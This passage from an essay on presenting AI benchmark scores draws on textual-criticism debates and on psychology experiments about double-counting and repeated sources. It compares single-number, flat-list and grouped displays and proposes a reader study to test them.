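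In one of Keeline's examples, from Tacitus, the manuscript M has *bellaturos* ("about to make war"), and the sixteenth-century scholar Beatus Rhenanus added two letters to make *rebellaturos* ("about to rebel"). One modern edition records this as "bellaturos, em. Rhen.", which is useless to anyone who doesn't know who "Rhen." is or that "em." means an emendation.

Keeline dreamed of a digital edition that records everything and lets readers choose what to display. They could swap a variant into the text with a click and judge it for themselves.

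S. Douglas Olson replied in *Further notes on the apparatus criticus* (2019) that the short notes on Tacitus were "exceedingly clear" to anyone willing to turn a few pages and look up the abbreviations. He also thought it reasonable for scholars to skip the apparatus, since the growth of classical studies has given them so much else to read. In his view, Keeline's dream could become a "dystopia" in which nobody could quote a line without first working through all its textual problems. He wanted evidence of demand before the profession paid for such editions.

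Neither Keeline nor Olson had counted how many readers use the notes or how often they misread them. In *The Digital Critical Apparatus*, Huskey and Cayless (2022) described the exchange as almost entirely theoretical and answered it from their experience of building digital editions of Latin texts. They argued that the two were mostly disagreeing about display. An editor can store the text, variants and reasons in one file, and software can turn that file into an interactive web page for one reader and a traditional printed page for another.

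This addresses Keeline's complaint about access, but Huskey and Cayless agree with Olson on the need for an editor. They write that if an edition is only a portal to every version of a text, the reader "must become an editor to use it effectively". Even with full access to the manuscripts, most people would want an expert's guidance.

Huskey and Cayless also noticed that letting readers swap variants freely can create a text that never existed, because a variant in one line sometimes makes sense only with a particular variant in another. Their format lets an editor link such variants so that they always change together.

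An interactive benchmark table should likewise switch the whole column of scores at once. In the ARC-AGI-3 scores discussed earlier, a reader who switched only GPT-6.2 Astra to its provider adapter would see it beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 81.2%, although Fable 5.2 leads when both use the standard harness.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A reader who does study a list of scores still has to allow for any overlap between the sources. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people do this when they know exactly how their sources overlap.

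The participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Knowing A's estimate, they could work out B's, C's and D's, so both groups had the same information.

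In one task, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with a mean of 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which have a higher mean, 9.88, because each includes A's high estimate of 12. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann measured each person's double counting with a number, χ:

answer = m + (3/8) × χ × (a − r)

where m is the mean of the four original estimates, a is A's estimate and r is the mean of the other three. Someone who fully untangles the averages has a χ of 0, and someone who simply averages the numbers on the screen has a χ of 1. In the example, a χ of 1 gives 7.75 + (3/8) × 5.67, or 9.88.

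The main comparison had 188 participants. In nine of the ten tasks, the two groups' answers differed significantly in the direction that double counting predicts. On average, χ was 0.38 higher in the group with overlapping sources. Most people in that group had a χ close to 0 or 1, so they tended to solve the problem or miss it completely. At normal stakes, the mistakes cost them about €2.70 each, almost half of what participants typically earned from their answers. Tripling the stakes made people spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the double counting.

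Two follow-up experiments are especially relevant to lists of scores. With only two computers and one average, the double counting disappeared. Enke and Zimmermann then gave 47 people four messages based on the same two estimates, so the extra messages contained no new information. The arithmetic was no harder, because one of the messages was still the correct answer, but people's answers got worse and χ rose by 0.34.

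In the other follow-up, 47 people did some tasks with overlapping sources and some with separate ones, and were told to pay attention to which was which. This lowered χ from about 0.54 to 0.29. The group that saw only separate estimates averaged 0.24, so seeing the two cases side by side removed most of the problem.

The participants knew exactly how the averages were made, whereas readers of benchmark scores seldom know where the numbers came from. On the other hand, four identical scores of 82% may be easier to recognise as copies than 10.5, 11 and 6 are as averages. The size of the effect may therefore be quite different for benchmark scores.

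### When one source looks like a consensus

People can calculate the answer to the container task, but readers of AI scores often make a looser judgement, such as how strongly to believe that a model is good at mathematics. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments on that kind of judgement, each with 240 American adults.

In the first study, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one positive article and one negative one. Two other groups each read four positive articles and one negative one. The positive articles cited four different experts in one of these groups and the same expert in the other. All participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

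The other experiments changed the topic or the procedure. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were than in the group that read one article on each side.

| Experiment | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, after recalling the sources | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, only people who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
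| Whether a bear was on a school campus | 23 | 4 |

In the first three experiments, four articles citing the same source persuaded participants about as much as four citing different sources. Repeating one source raised ratings by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Most participants could pick out the names of the experts they had read about, so poor memory does not explain the result.

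People may have had a sensible reason to trust a repeated source. If four journalists all choose the same expert, that expert may be unusually good. Yousif and colleagues used student essays in their second experiment because students could not have checked the claims themselves, but readers could still have assumed the students chose the most convincing source. If four careful websites copy one tester's score, that may be some evidence of the tester's reputation, but it is not another measurement of the model.

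The fourth experiment does not show that participants entirely ignored the overlap between sources. Before reading the articles, half of them said that separate sources would be more believable than one repeated source. Their ratings then differed by six points between the two cases, which was not statistically significant. But each group had only about 40 of these people, so the experiment would usually have missed a real difference of that size.

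In the bear experiment, by contrast, people gave little weight to repetition when four articles relied on one student's sighting. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know directly, such as economic forecasts. A benchmark score resembles both cases. Whether someone ran the test is a matter of fact, like whether the student saw the bear, but "this model is the best at coding" sounds more like an expert's opinion. A note such as "one organisation ran this test and three websites repeat its score" might encourage readers to treat the score more like the sighting, although nobody appears to have tested this.

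Later studies found that people sometimes distinguish between separate and repeated sources. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* reported that a team at the University of New South Wales replicated the illusion in 2022. The team found that separate sources were more persuasive only when the materials strongly emphasised their independence.

Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They showed people invented social media posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one post on each side and then adding three at a time to one side until it had ten. Each post cited a different expert in one group, while in the other the posts on the larger side all cited the same expert.

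Confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups after the first three extra posts. After that, it kept rising with new experts but levelled off with the repeated one. The pattern appeared in both experiments, with 132 people in the first and 146 in the second, although the statistical evidence was only moderate in the first. The researchers excluded people who failed memory checks, such as those in the repeated-source group who picked more than two experts' names from a list, so readers who pay less attention might be worse at telling repeated sources from new ones.

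Even in this study, people did not discount the first few repetitions. Most models have only a few published scores for any one benchmark, so an apparatus entry would usually list few enough scores that repetition would still mislead readers.

Averages can also hide differences between readers. In Alister and colleagues' *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims from mock social media posts. Almost all moved towards the consensus, but according to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% consistently gave more weight to separate sources, and this minority produced the small average effect. A display that works for the attentive minority may therefore mislead most readers.

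### Trust in one forecast and in many

Sources can also disagree, and readers then have to decide how much to trust any of them. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) showed 1,299 people across three studies line charts of predicted COVID-19 deaths with varying numbers of forecasts. Participants rated their trust in each chart and predicted the trend themselves.

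Trust rose with the number of forecasts shown, then levelled off at around six to nine. But people also gave some of their highest ratings to simple charts, including those with a single forecast or one 95% confidence interval. The interval was also the display most likely to lead people to mispredict the trend.

A publisher who judges a table by how much readers trust it might therefore choose a single number for the wrong reason. Forecast lines differ from benchmark scores, though. They show predictions, and readers can see their spread at a glance, whereas 12 scores from different harnesses need labels.

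None of these experiments used benchmark tables, and no published study appears to have compared how people read one score, a list of scores, and a list grouped by source. The experiments suggest mistakes that readers could make with AI scores, but they don't measure how often readers make them.

### What readers of AI scores asked for

The closest evidence about actual readers of AI evaluations comes from Reuel and colleagues, who developed Evaluation Cards, the system that flags missing settings and conflicting scores. Between February and April 2026, they interviewed 12 people from nine organisations in North America, Europe and Asia. Seven had technical roles, two worked in policy, and three did both.

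The policy readers wanted clear takeaways because they had little time to piece together technical details. All of them also wanted to know whether a score came from the model's developer or someone else. Technical readers asked for more detail on the settings and the grading method.

The two groups overlapped more than this division suggests. Nearly everyone raised reproducibility, including four of the five people with policy roles. They wanted to know whether enough information existed for someone to repeat the test, though not all of them wanted to read a list of temperatures and token limits.

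The interviews shaped the system's two views of each record. The plain-language summary view has short notes on what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. The research view includes details of any AI model that graded the answers.

This is close to what Huskey and Cayless proposed for Latin texts, which was one set of data with several displays. It also partly answers Olson's objection, because a policy adviser can use the summary without doing a tester's work. But the summary's value depends on which caveat it features. If it mentions the missing temperature but not that two scores came from different scaffolds, someone who reads only the summary will miss the more important problem.

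The interviewees generally liked the system. One said it was better than their other ways of reviewing results, and another said the time it saved was "huge". This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers interviewed people recruited through their own networks about their own product, and they acknowledge that they may have missed critical views. People can also misread a display they like, as the forecast studies suggest. Reuel and colleagues were still planning systematic usability tests when they described the system.

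### Quoting one score from the list

A longer list also gives people more scores to choose from. Someone who wants to praise a model can quote its highest score, a critic can quote its lowest, and both can cite the same respected database.

Evaluation Cards lists three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and they range from 84.7% to 98.9%. An advocate could write that GPT-5 "scored 98.9%, according to Evaluation Cards", and a competitor could write the same sentence with 84.7%. Both would be quoting the database accurately, but a score's inclusion there is not an endorsement.

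Another entry, for Llama 3.2 on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, lists 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. A reader who quotes either score without checking which model it belongs to could attribute it to the wrong one.

Selection can create a lead even when every score is honest and the setups match. Suppose two equally good models each have five independent scores, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. By the earlier calculation, the highest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, and the lowest is too low by the same amount. An advocate who quotes one model's highest score and the other's lowest will on average report a lead of

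2 × 1.16 × 1.5 ≈ 3.5 points

With ten scores for each model, the lead grows to about 4.6 points. The longer list is better evidence that the models are equal, but it also gives the advocate more extreme numbers to quote.

The main reply to this objection about selective quotation is that other people can check the list. If an advocate quotes only the 98.9% from an apparatus, a critic can open the entry and find the 84.7%. A publisher who privately chooses one score and discards the others is also being selective, but readers have no record to check.

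That reply depends on someone checking. Many news reports repeated OpenAI's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 even though the much lower standard-harness score was also public.

A compiler can make selective quotation harder by keeping the important qualification next to each number. "98.9%, Artificial Analysis, not adopted" is harder to misuse than a bare 98.9%. The database could also supply a ready-made citation with the adopted score and the range of the other scores. Writers could still remove the qualification deliberately, but they would be less likely to lose it by accident.

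The compiler's labels can also mislead when people quote them out of context. Reuel and colleagues worry that a developer could present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, even though a badly designed test can have all its fields filled in.

### Three displays of the same scores

In the earlier example, four websites reported 82% from one test run and a fifth source reported 78% from another. If both runs used the same setup, a publisher could display the scores in three ways.

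```
One number
    80%

Flat list
    Site A     82%
    Site B     82%
    Site C     82%
    Site D     82%
    Tester E   78%

Grouped by origin
    Adopted score: 80%, the mean of two runs
    Run 1      82%   Site A; repeated by Sites B, C and D
    Run 2      78%   Tester E
```

The single number is the quickest to read and, in this case, a sensible estimate. Readers also cannot mistakenly count copied scores as separate results, because they never see the copies. But the single number hides the disagreement between the runs, and readers cannot tell whether the publisher averaged two tests, copied one website or made the number up.

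The flat list shows the disagreement but encourages the wrong conclusion about it. Four agreeing sources seem like stronger evidence than one, and a reader who averages the listed scores gets 81.2%. The experiments suggest that many people would make this mistake, perhaps even after reading a note that the four sites shared a source.

The grouped list has the same sources as the flat list, but readers compare two runs instead of five websites. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiments, people double counted less when they had fewer messages to compare and when the instructions drew attention to the overlap. Grouping gives readers fewer items to compare and draws attention to which sources overlap. The adopted score at the top also gives hurried readers an answer without hiding how the compiler reached it.

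| Ground for comparison | One number | Flat list | Grouped under an adopted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow, if the reader checks the sources | Fast for the adopted score, slower for the notes |
| Disagreement between runs | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Repeated scores | Hidden | Look like extra evidence | Listed under the run they came from |
| Selective quotation | Only the publisher can choose, and nobody can check | Anyone can choose, and others can check | Anyone can choose, but each score has its status beside it |
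| Work for the compiler | Choosing a score | Collecting scores | Tracing, grouping, choosing and explaining |

Labels alone may not be enough. In Yousif and colleagues' third experiment, asking people to recall the sources before giving their ratings made little difference. Enke and Zimmermann had more success when they showed people the separate and overlapping cases together. The tasks differed, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a display should state the count, such as "two runs, five reports", instead of expecting readers to work it out from five citations with the same website in the small print.

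Grouping also applies to scores calculated from other scores. HELM's record for one version of GPT-4o lists results on five benchmarks and their mean, 0.634. Evaluation Cards marks the mean as a summary and leaves it out of its overall averages. Otherwise it would count the five results twice, much as people in the container experiment counted computer A's estimate more than once.

A serious weakness of the grouped display is that a wrong grouping looks as authoritative as a right one. Readers lose real evidence if the compiler treats two separate runs as copies, and if two copies are listed as separate runs, they still look like independent results, which the grouping was supposed to prevent. Software cannot yet do this work unsupervised. When Reuel and colleagues checked how well their software matched different names for the same thing, it had correctly matched only 77.4% of a sample of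 200 benchmark names, compared with 98.3% for model names.

Putting scores of unknown origin under a separate heading makes the grouped list less tidy and leaves readers with some of the flat list's problems, but forcing every score into a group would be worse. If almost every score is of unknown origin, grouping helps little, and the compiler may do better to print one documented score with a clear warning about the rest.

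A fairly small experiment could test whether the grouped display works. Researchers could show each person one of the three displays, based on scores with known origins, and ask for an estimate of the model's true score and how far off it might be. Using the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two displays would take

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63 people per display

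Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 174 participants per group. The experiment should include both AI engineers and policy staff, because a display that helps one group may confuse the other. It should also ask participants to write a one-sentence summary for a colleague, to show which number they quote and whether they keep its qualification.
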